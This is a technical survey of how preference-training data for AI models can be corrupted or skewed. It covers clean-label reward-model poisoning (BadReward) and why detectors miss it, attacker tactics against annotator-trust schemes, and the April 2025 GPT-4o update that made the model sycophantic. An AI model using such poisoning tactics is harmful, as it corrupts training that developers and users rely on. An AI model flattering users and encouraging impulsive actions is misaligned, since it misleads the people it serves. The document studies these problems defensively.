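An attacker may not need false labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied BadReward, an attack on image generators. The preferred image in each poisoned pair looks normal and fits its prompt, but tiny changes to its pixels make the reward model's image encoder register a concept that isn't visibly there. Annotators honestly prefer this image to a poor alternative, and training then links the hidden concept to high reward. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the concept appeared in up to 97% of images for the prompts the attacker targeted,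 although one of the six attacks failed on one of the two generators. Image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed.

No estimate of label reliability can detect this, because the labels are correct. Three people judged 120 of the pairs without knowing their origin. Their majority verdict matched the intended label in 92% of cases, and they flagged only one pair as odd. An annotator who labels such pairs would also pass tests with known answers and keep a high trust score.

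Statistical detectors did little better. Duan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, so flagging at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. Detectors based on a clean reward model's scores caught at most 8.6%. The best of the six detectors measured how unusual the preferred image's features were. It caught 23.8%, though some of that may be because different image generators produced the clean and poisoned data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 6.4%.

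In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, the better reward-based detector would flag 172 poisoned pairs and 4,900 clean ones. Deleting all the flagged pairs would lower the poisoned share from 2.00% to 1.93%.

These rates don't carry over directly to language models, because the attack requires knowledge of the encoder and text can't be altered imperceptibly the way pixels can. But they show that provenance has to cover the responses as well as the labels, since a careful annotator offers little protection if a stranger wrote both answers.

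### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers flips that stay fixed throughout training. A product that keeps learning from its users faces an attacker who can watch the model and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive limits on the harm that such an attacker can do. At each step, the training algorithm receives a poisoned data point with a fixed probability. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and may choose any point z from a permitted set. For any function λ of the parameters θ,

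long-run average harm ≤ maximum over θ and z of [expected λ(next θ) + harm(θ) − λ(θ)]

In the long run, the distribution of θ stops changing, so the two λ terms cancel on average and only the harm remains. Every λ gives a valid limit on the harm, but it is hard to find one that gives a low limit and is feasible to compute. Bose and colleagues find one for estimating an average and for two-class linear classifiers, but they offer no certificate for a reward model or for DPO.

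For such a guarantee, the developer needs to limit both the effect of any one data point and the attacker's share of the data. Suppose the developer keeps a running average, 1% of the incoming values are the attacker's, and each of those must lie within 10 units of the true mean. The attacker can then shift the expected estimate by at most 0.1 units, even by choosing each value in response to earlier ones. The attacker's share is hard to limit on a website where anyone can open another account.

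### Trust before the first label

A developer can set a source's initial trust from its provenance and update it as checks come in. As in the topic estimates for individual annotators, the starting trust can count as extra labels. In a Beta(a, b) prior, a is the number of correct ones and b the number of wrong ones, so the expected reliability after some checks is

(a + correct) / (a + b + all checked)

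A vetted source might start at Beta(18, 2) and an unknown one at Beta(2, 2):

| Labels checked so far | Vetted source | Unknown source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 correct | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 8 correct, 2 wrong | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 5 correct, 5 wrong | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 100 correct | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The flip-probability loss ignores labels with a reliability of 0.50, which is where the unknown source starts, so its labels have no effect until some have been confirmed. After ten confirmed labels, the gradient at a margin of zero is 0.36 for the unknown source and 0.43 for the vetted one. After a hundred, the two gradients are nearly equal.

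The ratio of a to b in a Beta(a, b) prior should reflect how accurate similar sources have been, and their sum should be larger if those sources were all about equally good. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same Beta(10, 2) prior for every annotator who compared the emotions in pairs of videos, but the method would work equally well with a different prior for each source.

A label can count as "confirmed" only if it matched an answer the developer already knew. If agreement with the model or with other users also counts, an attacker with a local majority can confirm their own labels. The learned weights that reduced the influence of bot votes on Arena also relied on a separate trusted set.

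Even sound checks don't solve the original example if the developer counts every label as independent evidence. Suppose vetted annotators with a reliability of 0.93 supplied the 200 correct labels, and accounts that had each passed ten checks supplied the 1,000 wrong ones. Each vetted label adds log 14 = 2.64 to the log-odds of the correct answer, for a total of 528. Each of the attacker's labels subtracts log 6 = 1.79, for a total of 1,792, so the attacker still has more than three times the weight of the vetted annotators. The developer could prevent this by capping the combined influence of unknown sources in each topic, for example at half that of the vetted ones. However, honest newcomers would then count for least in topics where vetted labels are scarce, which is where the developer needs them most.

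### Sources that turn, and accounts that cost nothing

A source with a long good record can keep a high reliability estimate well after its labels turn bad. An unknown source with 200 correct checks has an expected reliability of 0.99. If it then starts to give only wrong answers, it takes 200 failed checks to bring the estimate down to 0.50. A developer who checks one label in 20 would accept about 4,000 bad labels before that happens.

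Giving recent checks more weight shortens the delay. With a running average like the one in *RE-PO*, in which each new result counts for a tenth, trust falls below one half after seven failures, or about 140 labels. But trust also recovers quickly. Ten correct answers would then bring it back to 0.82, so an attacker could alternate between good and bad periods. To catch sudden rather than gradual changes, three consecutive failures are reason enough to suspend a source and review its recent work, because a source that is right 99% of the time will fail three checks in a row only about once in a million tries. It also helps to hold new labels back until some of the batch has passed a check, because lowering a source's trust doesn't undo the effect of labels already used to train the model.

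Some attackers can mix false labels with honest ones from the start, rather than building trust first and switching later. If 100 accounts each give 190 honest labels and 10 false ones on the target topic, every account is 95% reliable and the attacker still places 1,000 false labels. The attacker also has to supply 19,000 honest labels, which the developer can use. To catch this attack, the developer has to concentrate known-answer checks on the topics where errors would do the most harm, instead of spreading them evenly.

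When accounts are free, users can replace a distrusted account with a new one, so a developer cannot effectively hold their trust below the level given to newcomers. If new accounts have no influence until ten of their labels have passed a check, an attacker must give 1,000 correct answers before 100 replacement accounts have any influence. Identity checks or a longer trial make replacing accounts harder, but they also drive away honest users. A developer who suspects that several accounts belong to one person can give the group a single trust estimate and a single cap.

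Signed trust carries another risk here besides adversarial majorities. An attacker could answer wrongly until the developer begins to reverse the account's labels, and then answer correctly so that the reversal creates errors. For anonymous sources, it is safer not to let trust fall below zero.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Honest users can distort a model too, if their feedback has too much influence. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together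 weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This case involves weighting whole reward signals rather than single preference pairs, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose the total reward is the primary signal plus λ times the user signal, and a flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the user signal. Training will favour flattery when λ exceeds ½. Checking individual ratings for errors wouldn't reveal the problem, since each thumbs-up may accurately record what a user liked.

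OpenAI also failed to catch the sycophancy in its tests before the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Those trials tracked thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared much of the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway based on the user data, and later called that decision wrong.

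OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and the company did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

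## When disagreement is not error

Most of the methods so far assume that each pair has one true preference, so they treat an annotator who keeps departing from it as unreliable. That assumption is reasonable for questions of fact. On questions of taste, politics or acceptable risk, people can sincerely want different things, and the same methods then count a different preference as an error.

Suppose 70% of annotators belong to a majority and 30% to a minority. On ordinary pairs, such as the one about boiling water, both groups prefer the same response. On disputed pairs they prefer opposite ones. Everyone is equally careful and reports their own group's preference 90% of the time. If a method takes the majority's preference as the truth, a minority annotator looks right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 10% of disputed ones. The estimated reliability then depends on the mix:

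| Share of pairs that are disputed | Estimated reliability of a minority annotator |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 30% |

At 50%, the flip-probability loss treats this careful person's labels as coin tosses and gives no weight to any of them, including the good ones on ordinary pairs. At 75%, it reverses the labels.

Estimating a separate reliability for each topic helps when expertise is uneven, but it makes matters worse here. On the disputed topic, the minority annotator gets η = 0.1, so the loss counts each of their labels as evidence for the opposite response. At a margin of zero, a minority annotator's vote for response B pushes the model towards A with a gradient of magnitude 0.4, the same as a majority annotator's vote for A.

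On a disputed pair, 66% of all labels favour the majority's choice, and plain training settles at a margin of 0.66. If the minority's labels get no weight, that share rises to 90% and the margin to 2.20. The flip-probability loss with η = 0.9 for the majority also treats the remaining 10% as error, so the margin grows without limit. The model's predicted probability for the majority's choice then approaches 1, even though nearly a third of equally careful people disagree.

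### A weight that decides whose preferences count

The estimated reliability in this example measures distance from the majority. A developer who uses it as a weight is choosing, perhaps without noticing, to teach the model the majority's preferences, because the number looks like a measure of quality. By contrast, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that on subjective tasks, such as labelling hate speech, researchers could assign higher quality scores to annotators from minority demographics. Both choices are value judgements, and either may be defensible.

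People often reply, correctly, that a single model has to settle on something. Equal weighting isn't neutral either. Raheja and Pochhi describe "preference collapse", in which a model trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference model always gives the highest-reward response and ignores minority preferences. But a model can settle in several ways. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single model should maximise the average reward across types of user, and shows that DPO instead follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they win comparisons.

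The average reward and the majority of labels can favour different responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 6. The average reward favours B by 1.2 points, yet under the Bradley–Terry model 53% of the labels favour A, because a very strong preference produces hardly more labels than a fairly strong one. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little. Trust weighting adds another rule, under which a minority may count for nothing. If the model must settle on one response, the developer should at least choose the rule deliberately.

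Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, infers a hidden true preference for each comparison. They describe this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting labels and say it isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. This describes the model fairly but doesn't change the training, because the summary still determines the label and each annotator's score still depends on how closely they match it.

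RGPO discards ties, which make up 32% of HelpSteer2, compared with 12% when every vote counts equally. Some developers discard contested data by hand. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students label its data and removed the 15% of samples on which they could not reach a consensus. Dropping a contested pair avoids training the model towards either response, but it leaves the model's existing preference in place.

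### Do filters catch spammers or dissenters?

Some annotators are careless, and a developer who kept every label for the sake of diversity would keep theirs too. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual methods find these people. They used the only two suitable datasets they could find in which the original researchers had identified spammers, using several kinds of evidence such as attention checks, and had kept their answers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated the same 350 items for safety, and 19 of them (15%) were spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 40 of 207 (19%) were.

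Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three common reliability scores and removed the lowest-ranked first. The first score was average agreement with the other annotators. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming.

On the Mechanical Turk survey, no score at any cut-off classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct decision and removing a genuine annotator adds one mistake, so at least half of the people removed at every cut-off were genuine. On DICES-350, average agreement and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine annotators, and the range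 of opinion generally narrowed.

The filters failed because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. In tests with simulated spammers, all three scores worked well on those who clicked at random, but only MACE worked on those who always gave the most common answer, and only on one of the two datasets.

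These are ratings and survey answers, and the study does not break its results down by demographic group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether reliability weighting or filtering in preference training reduces the influence of demographic or cultural minorities, but there is reason to expect that it could. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined datasets of toxic and hateful language and found that polarised ratings were linked to annotators' ethnicity in all but one. Transgender annotators, though few, showed the most polarisation in the only dataset that recorded transgender identity. A score based on agreement would probably be lower for such annotators.

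### What anonymous votes cannot show

If labels don't show who gave them, better statistics may not help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one two-way comparison per person cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population, however many people take part. (Raheja and Pochhi cite this result but attribute it to Qin and colleagues.) The proof needs only one example, in which half the population scores responses with some function and the other half with its negative. If d is A's score minus B's under the first function, the first half chooses A over B with probability σ(d) and the second with probability σ(−d). These average to ½ on every pair, as they would if everyone chose at random.

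Choices among three responses can separate the two cases. Take three responses that differ only in how formal they are. Half the population scores them 3, 0 and −3, from most to least formal, and the other half −3, 0 and 3. If each person picks a favourite, with probabilities in proportion to e^score, the results are:

| Population | Most formal | Middle | Least formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
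| Coin-tossers | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Both populations split evenly between any two of these responses, but when all the responses are offered together, few people choose the middle one if the population consists of two opposed halves. The general theorem, from econometrics, requires that rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary enough, and that the responses people are shown not depend on their type. Many varied two-way comparisons from the same person also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

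Less symmetrical mixtures can show up even in two-way votes. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, random errors around a single ordering cannot explain the cycle, but it can arise from several groups that each have a consistent ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a model with several orderings, each with its own rate of random choice. For human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, the paper estimates the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orderings. The estimates for some language models were higher, so an AI judge's contradictory labels may not be pure noise either. The method needs many comparisons among the same items (50 in this case), which language-model data rarely provide.

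### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions, which can measure effort, can also separate wavering from settled disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that for any pair

(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person changes their answer) = τ/2

where τ measures persistent disagreement. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, τ is the variance, from one person to the next, of each person's average answer. A "no preference" button reveals a third possibility, which a forced choice hides. The table applies this to three populations that produce the same anonymous votes as the disputed pairs above:

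| Population | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% favour A and 30% favour B, each reporting it 90% of the time | 66% | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A with probability 66% | 66% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 32% always prefer A, the rest don't care | 66% | 45% | 34% | 68% |

For the first population, a developer might train separate models or choose a rule for combining the groups' preferences. For the second, averaging more labels is enough. For the third, a tie is usually the right label for the pair.

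Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated data, with 512 single labels per pair and up to 64 repeats. No developer would collect that many, but the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could take 400 pairs on one topic and collect three labels for each, two from one person and one from another. The estimated gap would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the 27-point gap in the first row. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preference is accounted for. If people remember their first answer, they change it less often, and the disagreement looks more persistent than it is.

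Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying the question as well as repeating it. A person with a settled preference should give the same verdict when the wording changes slightly or the responses are swapped. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 cases in another dataset, PRISM, in which one person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that in 57% of the cases the annotator had no real opinion, as with ratings of a simple greeting. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

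Judging annotators by their self-consistency is fairer to those with minority views than judging them by their agreement with others, because they would pass as easily as anyone in the majority. *ARTICLE* (2024) uses self-consistency partly for this reason. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, which suggests that a consistency filter would not single out one group. But removing the least consistent annotators still reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators had tended to be more lenient. No one has tested whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

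Annotators may differ persistently because of their values, but also because of fixed habits, such as always picking the longer response, or because they read the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, for example, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions in that case, since a personalised model would only preserve the misunderstanding. Interviewing a few annotators would probably reveal the misunderstanding sooner than collecting more labels.

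### Agreement within groups

A developer who knows each annotator's group can compare annotators within the same group. If half the pairs in the example are disputed, two minority annotators agree 82% of the time, while a minority and a majority annotator agree 50% of the time. Someone who clicks at random also agrees with everyone 50% of the time, so agreement within the group distinguishes minority annotators from random clickers.

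This requires several labels per group on the same items, and such labels are scarce for the groups at risk. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which compares language models' ratings with those of different demographic groups, notes that many items had only one Black or Asian annotator. Uneven numbers of ratings per group can also create false differences. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each item, most gaps between groups shrank substantially for models without instruction training, and a few changed sign.

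### Separate preferences for each group

The same comparison can go into the reward model. One simple design gives group g the reward r + d_g, where all groups share r, and a penalty keeps each group's adjustment d_g small unless its labels support a larger one. With m_g for the margin under that group's reward, the flip-probability formula becomes

P(label) = η σ(m_g) + (1 − η) σ(−m_g)

Reliability now means how often an annotator agrees with their own group's preference. The minority annotator gets η = 0.9, the same as annotators in the majority, and someone who clicks at random still gets ½.

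Small groups remain a problem because the penalty pulls their rewards towards the shared one, and developers may leave them out. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), which models how annotators of different races judge toxic language, dropped three of seven racial groups from one dataset because they had too few labels.

Chidambaram and colleagues do without group labels. Their method, EM-DPO, trains several copies of the language model, one for each hidden type of annotator, and alternates between two steps. The first estimates each annotator's type:

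P(type k) ∝ (share of type k) × product of P_k(label) over the annotator's labels

where P_k is the probability under copy k. The second trains each copy with DPO, weighting every annotator's labels by the probability that they belong to that type. This is expectation-maximization again, with a hidden type for each annotator in place of a hidden correct answer for each pair. Once the copies have learned the two preferences in the example, ten labels on disputed pairs are usually plenty. If nine fit the minority's preference and one the majority's, the odds that the annotator belongs to the minority are (0.3/0.7) × 9⁸, or about 18 million to one.

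One test used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per simulated user. It measured how often the best-suited copy ranked test responses correctly:

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
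| Separate models, true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to results with known types remained. Another test simulated users from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 answers each. EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, and for Pakistan from 75.4% to 76.7%, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. Even separate models for the true countries beat ordinary DPO by only about a point on average, so separating people could help little in this test.

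Separate models also require the developer to know which one a new user needs. For a single model, Chidambaram and colleagues propose minimising the worst group's regret, which is the reward that group loses by not having a model trained for it alone. During training, their algorithm repeatedly increases the weight on the groups with the most regret. This weight multiplies the loss as a trust weight does, but it favours the people the model serves worst. In the poll experiment, the algorithm cut the worst group's regret to 1.73, from 3.18 under ordinary DPO, although both figures were calculated using rewards from EM-DPO's own models.

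### Minorities and coordinated attackers

Any method that protects a consistent minority can also protect attackers. A hundred accounts that all prefer the same harmful answers will pass consistency checks, agree with one another and form their own type in EM-DPO. Signed trust has the opposite problem, because it reverses the labels of a sincere minority along with those of an adversary. The developer cannot tell a sincere minority from attackers by labels alone, so they have to rely on provenance, such as how the annotators were recruited and whether they are separate people, and judge which preferences the model should serve.

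For vetted annotators, a simpler remedy is to estimate reliability only where a correct answer exists. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using unambiguous test questions and records such as the time spent on each task. In the running example, the minority annotator is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs, the same as everyone else, while a random clicker is right on half. If the developer uses those estimates on the disputed pairs too, the clicker's labels get no weight and the minority keeps its 30% of the remaining vote. This approach doesn't penalise anyone for what they prefer, though accuracy on factual questions may be an imperfect guide to care on questions of value.
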